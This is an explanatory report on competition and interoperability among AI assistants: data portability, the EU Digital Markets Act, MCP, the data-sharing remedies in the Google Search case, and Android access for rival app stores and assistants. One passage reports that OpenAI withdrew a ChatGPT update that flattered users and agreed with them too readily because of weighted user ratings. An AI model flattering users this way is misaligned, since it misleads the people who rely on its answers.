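ChatGPT and Claude users can request a file of their conversations. To move memories, new Claude users paste a prompt from Anthropic into their old assistant, which writes out what it has stored, and then paste the answer into Claude. Google has added tools for bringing memories and past chats into Gemini. These steps take minutes but move only part of what people have built up.

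| What the user has | What moves | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Past conversations | Text, in an exported file | The new assistant may not be able to search it like its own history |
| Memories | A written summary | Details that the old assistant left out of the summary |
| A custom GPT | Instructions and files, copied by hand | Links to outside systems and the people who used it |
| Connected accounts | Nothing | The user has to sign in and grant permission again |

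Much is lost when a GPT is converted to a plugin, even though both are OpenAI products. Januschewsky (2026), in *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet*, worked through OpenAI's instructions for the conversion. The written instructions, reference files and connected apps move across, but the choice of model, the custom links to outside systems and the sharing settings do not. Each new plugin starts as private, so a builder whose GPT had thousands of users has to invite them again. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* also warns that people with access to a public GPT may not have access to the plugin that replaces it.

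Builders were unhappy about this. A thread about access on OpenAI's developer forum had 112 replies by mid-November, up from 44 a month earlier. People with problems are more likely to post on a forum, so the thread is weak evidence of how many builders were affected. For most GPTs, which only their makers used, copying a page of instructions is probably enough.

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), written before AI assistants had memories, lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format and pass it to another company. Regulators read "provided" to include records of what a person did, but not conclusions the company drew from them. A user who told ChatGPT about a peanut allergy could export that fact. If ChatGPT inferred from past conversations that the user prefers blunt advice, the right might not cover that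 inference, though the user could still ask to see it. The GDPR also doesn't require other assistant providers to accept the exported data.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers because they control an important gateway between businesses and users. A gatekeeper must give users continuous, real-time access to their data, including data generated by their activity, and let them pass it to others free of charge. Another assistant could then stay up to date with a person's ChatGPT history, so the person could use both without explaining everything twice.

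OpenAI is not a gatekeeper under the DMA. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the separate Digital Services Act, which deals with risks such as harm to minors or elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched". ChatGPT's search function alone had 159.1 million users in the EU, and one of the DMA's thresholds is 45 million a month. They point out that the DMA does not list generative AI among the services it covers, so the most likely route to designation is to treat ChatGPT as a search engine.

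The DMA may also cover ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, which it defines as software that handles requests or questions and, on that basis, gives access to other services. The lawmakers had Siri and Alexa in mind, but the definition fits ChatGPT better as it offers more apps. The Commission's choice of category matters because a gatekeeper that runs a virtual assistant has to let other companies use the same features as its own services, free of charge. That duty addresses plugins far more directly than the rules for search engines do.

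### Could a leader abandon the standard?

Companies have abandoned voluntary standards before. Google launched its messaging service Talk in 2005 on an open protocol and let its users exchange messages with people on other services. It dropped that link in 2013 when it replaced Talk with Hangouts. Facebook opened its chat to outside programs through the same protocol in 2010 and ended that access five years later. Both companies gained by joining a common standard while they were building an audience and lost little by leaving it afterwards.

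If OpenAI stopped accepting MCP, the 200 tool makers in the earlier example would have to write 200 new connectors for ChatGPT, but their existing servers would still work with the other four assistants. Most companies would probably pay for both a connector and a server, because ChatGPT has too many users to ignore. Rival assistants would suffer only if small developers could afford just one. In messaging, by contrast, Google's decision immediately cut people off from their contacts.

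A quieter method would be to keep MCP and add features that work only in ChatGPT. Microsoft used this approach with Java. OpenAI already has some features like this, such as functions that let an app open files from the user's ChatGPT library. Developers who depend on them will find it harder to support other assistants. So far, though, OpenAI has mostly moved towards the shared standard. In May 2026 it adopted common settings for how apps match the host's colours, and in July it began to retire one of its own labels in favour of the shared equivalent.

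American antitrust law would do little to stop OpenAI from changing course. The D.C. Circuit held Microsoft liable for deceiving Java developers but not for making an incompatible version of Java, so OpenAI would be fairly safe if it announced the change.

An order to adopt MCP now would add almost nothing, since every large assistant supports it, and might freeze a young protocol that still changes several times a year. It would be more useful for a regulator to require a dominant assistant to give long notice before dropping compatibility, apply the same review and permission rules to its own features as to outside plugins, and let approved tools appear in several assistants on equal terms. OpenAI chose to support MCP for its own reasons, just as Microsoft chose to publish its APIs. These rules would be easier to write and enforce while OpenAI still wants other companies' tools.

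## Data sharing ordered in the Google Search case

Google Search gets better as more people use it, because Google learns from what they type and which results they choose. It has no outside apps, and one person gains nothing directly when another person uses it. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. In 2025 he ordered Google to share some of the data it learns from with competitors, including companies that make chatbots.

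### How searches improve a search engine

A search engine copies web pages (crawling) and organises the copies in an index. When someone types a query, it picks pages from the index and ranks them. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, found that Google uses data from its users at every stage. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first two results, click the third and don't come back, Google can rank that page higher for the next person. It can also crawl popular pages more often to keep its copies up to date. Better results attract more searches, which produce more data.

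The extra data help most with rare queries. Suppose a search engine needs 50 searches for a phrase to learn which result people prefer, and Google gets 90% of all searches and a rival 10%. If people type the phrase 10,000 times a month, both engines have plenty of data. If they type it 100 times a month, Google learns the answer in under three weeks, while the rival needs five months, by which time the best answer may have changed.

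Most search phrases are rare. One analysis covered 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or its biggest competitor, Bing, over seven days. It found that 93% appeared only on Google, 4.8% only on Bing, and about 2% on both.

Google's contracts steered this data to Google. For more than a decade it paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine, including more than $26 billion in 2021. The contracts covered about half of all American searches, and another 20% came through copies of Chrome, Google's own browser, that people had downloaded. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020, when its share on phones was about 95%.

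Advertising revenue reinforced the loop. More searches let Google sell more advertisements, and with no serious competitor it could also raise their price. It spent part of the profit on the next round of contracts. Distributors told the court that they could not afford to leave Google, and investors saw little point in financing a new search engine.

Judge Mehta regarded the loop as a feature of search that the contracts had not created, but had strengthened for Google and weakened for everyone else. Google wanted him to calculate how much of its data came from the illegal contracts before he ordered it to share any. He answered that the law does not require such precision, so nobody has measured how large Google's lead would have been without the contracts. Google already had 80% of searches in 2009, which suggests that its lead would have been large anyway.

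### New limits on Google's contracts

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025. The judgment took effect 60 days later and runs for six years, until February 2032. Google may still pay to be the default search engine, but it may not make payments, or licences for the Play Store or any other Google app, conditional on a phone maker or carrier refusing a rival's search engine, browser or AI product. It may not require phone makers that want the Play Store to install Search, Chrome or the Gemini assistant. Contracts that pay for the placement of any of these products must end within a year.

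Google wanted looser rules for Gemini than for Search, so that it could withhold apps such as Maps and YouTube from phone makers that did not distribute Gemini on its terms. It argued that it had no market power in chatbots and that Microsoft did the same with Copilot. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Mehta gave Gemini the same limits as Search. He wrote that he had seen no evidence about Microsoft and that the remedy was meant to let others compete, not to keep Google level with them.

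Google also proposed multi-year contracts that partners could leave annually. The government objected that Google could discourage partners from leaving, for example by raising its payments each year, and the judge insisted that contracts actually expire. He also covered refusals to deal, because Google could otherwise have turned away a phone maker that wanted the Play Store without Search, even if no contract contained that condition.

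### What Google must share

Only "qualified competitors" can use the sharing provisions. A company can apply if it offers or plans to offer a search engine, search advertisements or a general-purpose AI assistant in the United States. It must meet data security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security, and show the government a plan to invest and compete "in or with" the search markets. The words "or with" allow an AI company to qualify without building a conventional search engine. Qualified competitors must reapply every year. The judge thought Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI would easily meet these requirements.

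| What Google must provide | Contents | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Index data | The address of each page in Google's web index, when Google first saw it and last crawled it, and a spam score | One snapshot, at marginal cost |
| Interaction data | What people searched for and how they responded to the results | At least two releases, at marginal cost |
| Search results | Ranked web results, with the maps, images and other features that Google already supplies to other companies | Five-year licence on commercial terms, capped at 40% of a competitor's queries in the first year |
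| Search advertisements | Text advertisements for a competitor to show with its own results | Five-year licence on commercial terms |

Marginal cost here means what Google spends to supply one more copy.

The interaction data come from Glue, a very large log of queries, results, clicks and other responses, and from the click data that Google uses to train RankEmbed, an AI model that is good at finding pages for unusual queries. Google keeps its models, its human raters' page scores, and its ranking formulas. Google's competitors will receive raw data and must build their own ranking systems with it, whereas Samba's programmers received descriptions of how Microsoft's protocols worked.

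The index data address what the industry calls the 80-20 problem. A company can fairly quickly build an index that answers about 80% of queries, but the rest depend on obscure pages that are hard to find. A list of the pages Google considers worth keeping shows a competitor where to look, but the competitor still has to crawl those pages because Google does not hand over their contents.

Until that work is done, a competitor can show Google's own results, an arrangement called syndication. A competitor with a billion American queries a year could send Google up to 400 million of them in the first year. It can choose which ones, so the cap is about twice what it needs for the difficult 20%. The cap then falls over five years to push the competitor to rely less on Google.

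The government wanted Google to supply search results at marginal cost too. Brave objected. It runs one of only three American search engines with their own index and sells its results to other companies, and it could not have matched a price that covered only Google's extra costs. Companies could also have rebranded Google's results without ever building anything themselves. The judge agreed and chose commercial terms instead.

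The judge refused to order other kinds of sharing because he thought their link to the illegal contracts was too weak. Google does not have to share its advertising data or its Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things that it builds partly from information businesses supply.

A technical committee of five experts will help to enforce the judgment. The Justice Department, one group of states and Google each choose a member, and those three choose the other two. The committee can interview Google's employees and study its source code. Its reports, unlike those of the committee in the American Microsoft case, can serve as evidence when the government asks the judge to enforce the judgment. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes how the committee should work. The group that wrote it included researchers and employees of DuckDuckGo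 and the advertising company adMarketplace, which could benefit from strict enforcement.

### Why the judge refused stronger remedies

Judge Mehta refused the government's request to make Google sell Chrome. Applying the D.C. Circuit's test from the Microsoft case, he found the link between Google's illegal contracts and its dominance too weak to justify a sale. The contracts had contributed significantly, but so had Google's better search engine and steady investment, and the government had never alleged that making Google the default in Chrome was illegal. Chrome also depends on Google's systems for signing in, storing data and updating itself, and the judge thought the browser would probably get worse under a new owner. For similar reasons, he rejected a proposal to make Google sell Android if competition had not improved after five years.

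He found the case for a ban on payments stronger. Without them, phone makers would have to look to other search engines for revenue. But he expected most to keep Google anyway because their customers preferred it. Google would then get the same searches without paying for them, saving tens of billions of dollars on Apple alone. Apple, other phone makers and small browser companies would lose income, which could mean higher phone prices and fewer new features. He said he would reconsider if the other remedies did not restore competition.

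Allowing payments is a problem because Google can usually outbid its rivals. Suppose Google earns $40 a year from a phone user's searches, and a rival with weaker results and fewer advertisers earns $20. Google can win the contract by offering slightly more than $20, and shorter contracts only make it do so every year. If shared data and advertisements raise the rival's earnings to $30, Google has to offer more than $30. It might still win, but phone makers would receive more of the profit, and a rival with a better product would be closer to winning. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that the remedies can succeed even if Google stays in first place.

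The judge also declined to order choice screens. He did not want to redesign Google's products, and he noted that Google had lost little of its share in Europe since phones there began to show them in 2020. Choice screens suit browsers better, because people can switch browsers with almost no effort. A search engine with few users gives worse answers to rare queries, so people who try it have a reason to go back to Google.

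### How chatbots changed the case

No witness at the main trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing was already discussing it. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since Google began showing AI answers at the top of its results, and people still rarely used chatbots to shop or to find a particular website.

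Chatbots made Judge Mehta stricter about some remedies and more lenient about others. He extended the contract limits to Gemini and let AI companies receive data because he feared Google would carry its dominance from search into AI. But he was more willing to let payments continue because AI companies had raised hundreds of billions of dollars and were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been in years, except perhaps Microsoft. He also allowed Google to promote Gemini in its own products, on the grounds that Meta, Microsoft and xAI do the same with their assistants.

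Judge Mehta's leniency therefore rests on a prediction that AI companies will compete with Google for default positions. The government can test this prediction each year when the contracts expire by checking how many go to companies other than Google and how much the losing bidders offered.

### The appeals

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Judge Mehta to suspend the data-sharing provisions during the appeal. According to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026), it particularly objected to sharing data with AI companies such as OpenAI, and argued that it could not recover its trade secrets if it later won the appeal. MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reported that Google also warned of risks to users' privacy. PYMNTS reported that Google did not ask him to suspend the contract limits.

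The judge refused to stay the judgment in May because sharing was "still months away", as quoted in MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), so nobody could yet say what harm it would do. Google can ask for a stay again later. The government and the technical committee first have to settle the privacy safeguards, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place. The six-year term has been running since February, so delay shortens the time in which competitors can use the data unless the judge extends it. The American protocol licences for Windows followed a similar course.

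Both sides are appealing. In July the enforcers asked the D.C. Circuit to uphold the finding against Google but reverse the decision to let it pay to be the default, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states say that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole case thrown out. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported that its October brief relied on the principle that "competition on the merits" is never illegal. The parties jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

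### The European order

The European Union reached a similar remedy without having to prove that Google broke the law. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper that runs a search engine must give other search engines access to anonymised search data. On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified how Google must comply, because Google's existing offer was ineffective. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), AI chatbots with search functions are eligible for the data, and Google must start sharing it in January 2027. The Commission issued a separate order on Android the same day.

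| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive data | Companies with an approved plan to compete in or with search | Search engines, including chatbots that search |
| Interaction data | At least two releases | Daily records |
| Price | Marginal cost | A formula based on cost |
| Other help | Index data, search results and advertisements | None |
| Duration | Six-year judgment | Five years of access |

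*Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports the daily records, the five years and the cost-based price. Daily data are much more useful for news and other fast-changing subjects. The American order offers more to a company starting from nothing, because it includes a list of pages and ready-made results.

Anonymisation matters more than any of these differences. Removing names is not enough, because people search for themselves, their relatives and their home towns. In 2006 the internet company AOL published searches by about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names, and *The New York Times* identified one woman from what she had typed. The simplest protection is to leave out any query that only a few people have typed, but those are the queries a competitor has the least data of its own about. In the earlier example, a rule that released only phrases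 with at least 1,000 searches a month would give the rival only data it hardly needs.

Google argued for a method that would have removed more than 90% of unique queries, but the Commission rejected it, as Rijo's title indicates. The order combines several layers of protection. It keeps a searcher's location only as a statistical region, typically the size of a province or large city. Before sharing anything, Google can check whether a recipient poses serious security or privacy risks. The Commission can change its method later in light of independent tests.

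Tests of the anonymised data should measure how useful the data are as well as how private. A search engine could train one ranking system on the anonymised data and another on its own data alone, then compare their results for rare queries. If the two did equally well, the shared data would not be helping the search engine with those queries, even if Google had complied fully with the order.

Google challenged the order in the EU courts in late September and asked them to suspend it, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

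### Interoperability in advertising technology

Google lost a separate American case about the software that places advertisements on other companies' websites. A publisher such as a newspaper uses an ad server to manage the space it has for sale, and an exchange auctions that space to advertisers. Google owns the leading ad server and the leading exchange, and had illegally tied them together. A publisher that switched to another company's ad server lost live bids from Google's exchange, so rivals could not win publishers over just by offering a better ad server.

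In September 2026 a federal court in Virginia ordered Google to send live bids from its exchange to rival ad servers. Google must also connect both products to Prebid, an open-source system for running ad auctions. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the court also ordered data sharing and limited Google's ability to favour itself in bidding.

The court refused to break up Google's ad tech business, calling the decision "not a close call", according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Law360 counted three failed attempts by American agencies to break up large technology companies. The Justice Department left open the possibility of an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

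This remedy is more like the equal-access rule for long-distance calls after AT&T's break-up than like the order in the search case. Publishers stayed with Google's ad server because Google withheld a connection from rival ad servers, and a court can order Google to provide it. Google will still own both products and profit if rival ad servers work slightly worse, so someone will have to keep measuring whether bids reach them as quickly and as often as they reach Google's.

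### Does the same loop operate in chatbots?

A chatbot would have a loop like Google's if its users' conversations improved its answers for everyone and a company with fewer users could not get the same improvement another way. The first condition is plausible, because people tell chatbots when an answer is wrong, rephrase misunderstood questions and rate replies, and OpenAI can use many of these conversations for training.

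The clearest evidence that such data can help comes from coding. In September 2025 the company behind the coding tool Cursor reported that it had trained the tool's autocomplete feature on which suggestions programmers accepted or ignored. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. These are the company's own figures for one feature, and acceptance does not prove that the code was good. But the method depends on having many users, so a start-up with a few hundred could not easily copy it.

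Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, made the best-known case against the loop in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024). They argued that if user data gave companies a decisive advantage, Google, Meta and Amazon should have led in generative AI. Instead OpenAI, which had far fewer users to learn from, released the chatbot that started the boom. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, is similarly sceptical. AI developers have other sources of data, including the public web, licensed collections and text written by other models.

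This argument is strong against the claim that having any large store of data is enough to win, but weaker against a feedback loop in chatbots, because nobody had a large store of chatbot conversations in 2022. Google's searches and Meta's posts were the wrong kind of data, so their failure to help is little evidence of what a billion people's conversations might do.

Judge Mehta found that Google does not use its search clicks to pre-train Gemini. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Google had considered using clicks and decided it was not worth doing. The government had little evidence that such data helped at later stages of training either, so the judge did not order Google to share what it uses to train Gemini. Google had a strong incentive to use the data if it worked, so its decision is good evidence that clicks add little to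 a general model.

Chatbot usage also offers a rough test of whether conversations improve chatbots as much as clicks improve search. In March 2025 Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini 140 million, a lead of nearly nine to one and about the same as Google's lead over all its rivals in search. If conversations helped that much, ChatGPT should have been pulling away from Gemini in quality by then. But the judge found that AI companies were constantly overtaking each other in quality, whereas Google's advantage in search had lasted for more than a decade. Google had the money and researchers to make up for having fewer conversations, though, so a small company might still be unable to keep up.

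User feedback can even make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. People liked the replies, so more ratings would not have corrected the problem.

The difference probably arises because a user's reaction tells a search engine more than it tells a chatbot. A search engine shows ten results and learns from the one that people choose. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and a user who believes a wrong answer leaves just as a satisfied user would. Reactions are more informative in programming, because the code runs or fails and the programmer keeps or deletes it. A data loop is therefore more likely to develop in coding tools and in agents that complete checkable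 tasks than in general conversation. Labs can also pay experts to produce and grade such tasks, so a company without many users could still compete but would have to spend more.

A good test of how much a company's user data improves its model would be to train the model with and without that data and give both versions the same tasks. The labs could run this test today but have little reason to publish the results. A regulator considering a data-sharing order for chatbots should ask for those results first.

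### What search data would do for an AI company

Search data can help an assistant even if they do little to improve the underlying model. Assistants search the web because a model has no information about events after its training ended and sometimes generates false claims. Like conventional search engines, they need good results, and unusual questions are the hardest for both. So the feedback loop in search can give Google's assistant an advantage even if chatbots have no such loop.

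Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a small-town pharmacy opens on Sundays. The index data would contain the pharmacy's web address, and the interaction data might show that people who ask this prefer that site to a directory. The assistant's company would still have to crawl the site itself. If the opening hours appear only in the details the pharmacy gave Google, the shared data would not include them. An American company could get them by requesting Google's search results, but only for a capped share of the company's queries.

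The judgment leaves some questions open for AI companies. Competitors may request results only for queries from human users, not for synthetic queries, which the judge described as made-up ones that a company sends to test its own engine. But an AI assistant often turns one question into several searches that the user didn't type. If those count as synthetic, the licence will be worth much less to OpenAI than to DuckDuckGo. Companies may use the shared data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertisements or an AI product that answers general questions. It is unclear whether a lab could train a ranking model on the data and then sell access to the model through an API.

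The order also gives no one permission to read publishers' pages. *Google Isn't Competing in AI on a Level Field*, an opinion piece (Jing, 2026), argues that access to these pages is Google's real advantage in AI. Publishers cannot block Google's crawler without disappearing from its search results, but many block OpenAI's. Google has let websites opt out of some AI training since 2023, though Jing thinks this option means little in practice. Judge Mehta declined to give publishers more control over how Google uses their content because he saw no connection to the illegal contracts. A competitor could therefore get the address of a newspaper article from Google, but the newspaper could still block it from reading the article.

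Shared search data would be most valuable to companies that already have an assistant, a crawler and engineers who work on ranking, such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. But the data would not bring anyone users. When a phone maker chooses Gemini as its built-in assistant, Google gains an advantage that rivals cannot offset with any amount of search data, and the US judgment lets Google pay for that placement one year at a time.

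## Opening Android to rival app stores and AI assistants

Google develops Android and runs its main app store, Google Play, and its built-in assistant, Gemini, so companies with rival stores or assistants depend on a competitor to reach Android users. An American court has ordered Google to offer rival stores inside Google Play and let them list Google Play's apps. The European Commission has ordered it to give other companies' assistants the same access to Android as Gemini. Rival stores face an indirect network effect much like the one that protected Windows, whereas rival assistants mainly lack Android features that Google has kept for itself.

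### Sharing the Google Play catalogue

Android has never banned other app stores, and one called SlideME opened several months before Google's own (Grush 2026, *I downloaded the first third-party app store from Google Play*). But to install a rival store, people had to find its website, download a file, change a setting and get past a warning, according to RevenueCat, which sells subscription software to app developers. Most people did not bother, so developers had little to gain from supporting these stores.

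Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google, and in 2023 a jury unanimously found that Google held an illegal monopoly. In October 2024 Judge James Donato issued a three-year injunction. Some of its terms resemble those of the 2002 Microsoft judgment. Google may not share revenue with phone makers, carriers or developers in return for favouring Google Play or shutting out rival stores. American developers may use their own payment systems and tell customers about lower prices elsewhere.

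These terms alone would have helped a new store very little, because it would still have had no apps or users. So Judge Donato also ordered Google to distribute rival stores through Google Play and give them access to its catalogue of apps. Naavik, a games industry research firm, quotes him as wanting them to have "a fighting chance of getting off the ground".

Giving rival stores access to Google Play's catalogue directly weakens the network effect, because a new store can offer the same apps on its first day without persuading any developer to join. In the first section's worked example, this access lowers the better platform's share from 100% to 58%.

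An Android app runs on the same phone whichever store it came from, so sharing the catalogue with rival stores takes very little work. A court could not have done the same for IBM's OS/2, because developers would have had to rewrite Windows programs to run on it.

### What a rival store gets

Google's notice to developers, *Play developers' app and game listings in the US*, explains how Google shares app listings with rival stores. Google gives a rival store each app's name, icon, description, screenshots and videos. When a user picks an app in the rival store, Google Play delivers the download on its usual terms and charges the developer its usual fee.

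The shared catalogue can therefore bring a store users, but not much money. If someone finds a game through a rival store and spends $10 in the game, and Google's fee is 20%, Google gets $2, the developer gets $8 and the rival store gets nothing. If the developer supplied the game directly to the rival store, and that store charged 10%, it would get $1 and the developer $9. The rival store has to either attract enough users with Google's catalogue to make direct deals worthwhile for developers, or earn money from advertising.

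Engadget's *Google ends its 30 percent app store fee* reports that Google is lowering its cut of in-app purchases from 30% to 20%. That may be the lawsuit's biggest benefit to developers, but it also leaves rival stores less room to undercut Google.

Developers can also opt out of the sharing, either entirely or for particular stores, but Google includes their apps by default. One guess, in Daring Fireball's blog post *Google and Epic Give Up Fighting* (2026), is that all the big developers will opt out, except perhaps game makers. A bank might not want its app in a store that sets its own content rules.

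If half the apps in the worked example opted out, the leading platform's share would rise from 58% to 64%. The actual damage would depend on which apps left. Catovic's figures for Apple's store suggest that a few hundred popular apps could matter more than a million others.

### The settlement and the first months

In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected Google's appeal and upheld the orders on the catalogue and on distributing rival stores, subject to reasonable security measures, according to JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict against Google*. That October Google began to let American developers use other payment systems and link to downloads outside Google Play.

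Epic and Google then settled, and asked Judge Donato to change the injunction so that Google would not have to carry rival stores in the United States. Google instead offered developers more freedom to distribute apps and take payments outside Google Play. Android Authority's *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (2026) links the deal to a surprise $800 million partnership between the two companies.

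Judge Donato repeatedly questioned whether the changes Epic and Google sought to the injunction would undermine competition, according to Daily Journal's *Epic, Google abandon bid to rewrite Google Play injunction* (2026). He had reason to be careful, because a settlement that suited Epic would not necessarily have helped other stores. The companies withdrew their request in July 2026. Their settlement still stands, according to MacRumors' *Google and Epic Abandon Injunction Modification Request* (2026), but the original order applies in the United States. Elsewhere, Google is setting up a separate programme for what it calls Registered App Stores.

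Google started sharing its catalogue and accepting rival stores on 22 July 2026. A store has to pay $5,000 to join and $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews. The injunction requires such charges to reflect Google's actual costs, according to SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Supreme Court.

In the first tests, rival app stores were hard to find and install. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* that Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps" at a hearing on 13 August and found only physical shops, such as Walmart. The judge told Google to make searches work even if users phrased them only "70 percent properly". Users also had to press a "View" button before installing a rival store, a step other apps don't require. The judge gave Google a week to remove such obstacles. He had already asked for monthly compliance reports.

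By then Google Play had one rival store, from the Lisbon company Aptoide. Google had pushed Aptoide out more than a decade earlier (Popa, 2026, *Google had to open the Play Store. Lisbon got there first*). In November Grush found Aptoide's games store easy to install but called the overall effort "fairly tepid" so far.

The injunction expires around 1 November 2027, so rival stores will have the catalogue for only about 15 of the injunction's 36 months unless the judge extends it. A store that is still small then could lose most of its apps at once. Developers and investors know this, so they have a reason to wait, which is the same expectations problem the remedy was supposed to solve.

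### Eleven Android features

An assistant does not need a catalogue of apps the way an app store does, since it can answer questions without any. But to act on a user's behalf, it has to hear the request, find the relevant information and operate the phone, and Google controls all three through Android.

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the operating-system features that its own services use. On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what this means for AI on Android. It lists 11 features in four groups, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers about the decision:

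| Group | Features | What another company's assistant will be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button; always-on wake word | Respond to a button or a spoken phrase, even when the screen is off |
| Context | Central access to app data on the phone; context-aware intelligence; live data from the microphone, camera and screen | Find a flight number in an email and offer it when the user needs it |
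| Actions | Built-in commands for apps; screen automation; control of system settings | Send a message, fill in an order or turn off Bluetooth |
| Resources | AI models built into Android; the assistant's own models on the phone; running in the background | Work quickly, offline or while the user does something else |

The April draft included a separate measure on proactive suggestions, but the final decision does not. Rivals can still offer such suggestions by using the features for context.

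### Ordering dinner by voice

The Commission gives the example of someone who asks an assistant to order food "as usual". That person might be driving home with Gemini installed on their phone but prefer another company's assistant.

A low-power processor in an Android phone listens all the time for "Hey Google", and Google has not let other companies use it for their own wake words. A driver who wanted to use a rival assistant would therefore have to stop, unlock the phone and open its app. Holding down the home button also opens Google's services.

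Next, the assistant has to find out what "as usual" means. Android's AppSearch lets an assistant search data from many apps in one place, but only the phone's default assistant can use it, and a phone can have only one default at a time (Scott Morton 2026, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*). If the driver keeps Gemini as the default, the rival can't look up past orders this way.

The assistant then has to place the order. Some apps offer built-in commands, such as "create a note", that Gemini can use through a system called App Functions. If the food app has none, Gemini can open it in a separate virtual window and tap the buttons while the user does something else. Google reserves this screen automation, which it calls Computer Control, for its own services.

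Finally, the assistant has to keep working while the phone is in the driver's pocket. Google gives its own apps better terms for running in the background. It already lets other developers use some of Android's small built-in AI models, which can recognise speech offline, but it does not guarantee those developers the same performance that its own services get.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers a partial way round these obstacles, though it doesn't help with the wake word. If the food company runs an MCP server, the rival can order through that instead of the app on the phone. But the company has to build the server and the user has to connect an account, whereas the app is already installed and signed in.

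All four steps have to work for the driver to get dinner. If Gemini succeeded at each step 95% of the time, it would complete 81% of orders. A rival that did equally well at three steps but succeeded at the fourth only 60% of the time would complete 51%. Most people would stop using it, even if its model were better than Gemini at interpreting their requests.

### Equal access in practice

The Commission requires Google to give other companies access as effective as its own. Google may not add unnecessary settings or steps, or reserve a feature for the default assistant. It must provide complete documentation, technical help and a chance to test, and it may not charge anything. The rule covers Android phones from other manufacturers as well as Google's.

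Google must also share any new function of these features when its own services get it. IBM's 1984 promise to the Commission let it wait up to about four months after announcing a product. The difference would matter on phones, where a few months' lead might be enough for people to form a habit.

Apps and users still decide which data to share with assistants, so a food company could decline to cooperate, just as developers can opt out of Google's catalogue. But Google must let other assistants use its own Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone apps. This removes an advantage that rivals would have struggled to match, because so many people keep their email and appointments with Google.

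Phone makers can still sell the default position, so a new phone may come with Gemini in the most prominent place, and a rival would have to persuade people to install its assistant. In the American search case, Judge Mehta banned Google from making Gemini a condition of getting the Play Store, but he did not order it to share Android's features. An American phone maker can therefore install another assistant, but that assistant still cannot do everything Gemini can.

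| Deadline | What Google has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certifying assistants |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the features, in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their wake words at once, in Android 19 |

The last of these measures may matter most for multi-homing, because a driver could ask one assistant about dinner and another for directions without changing a setting. Until it takes effect, a user may have to replace Google's wake word with a rival's, which is a bigger step than trying a second assistant alongside the first.

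The Commission's decision binds Google, but this kind of proceeding cannot lead to a fine. If Google does not comply, the Commission has to open a separate investigation. Its case against Microsoft took years to produce usable documentation, even with daily fines.

### The case for acting early

Fiona Scott Morton, an economist and senior fellow at the think tank Bruegel, argues that giving rival AI assistants access to Android will stop the market from tipping. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant has to reach them through it. If only Gemini works well there, people will use Gemini, and Google will learn from their requests while its rivals do not. She sees the same pattern in Google's search contracts. The authorities spent more than a decade on the search cases and changed little, so she thinks preventing a monopoly is far better than trying to undo one.

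Her comparison with search is stronger on access than on data. The search case showed that clicks improve a search engine a great deal, but there is little evidence so far that conversations improve a chatbot as much. ChatGPT also reached hundreds of millions of people as an ordinary app, without any of the 11 features, so Google's control of Android has not yet determined which chatbot people use.

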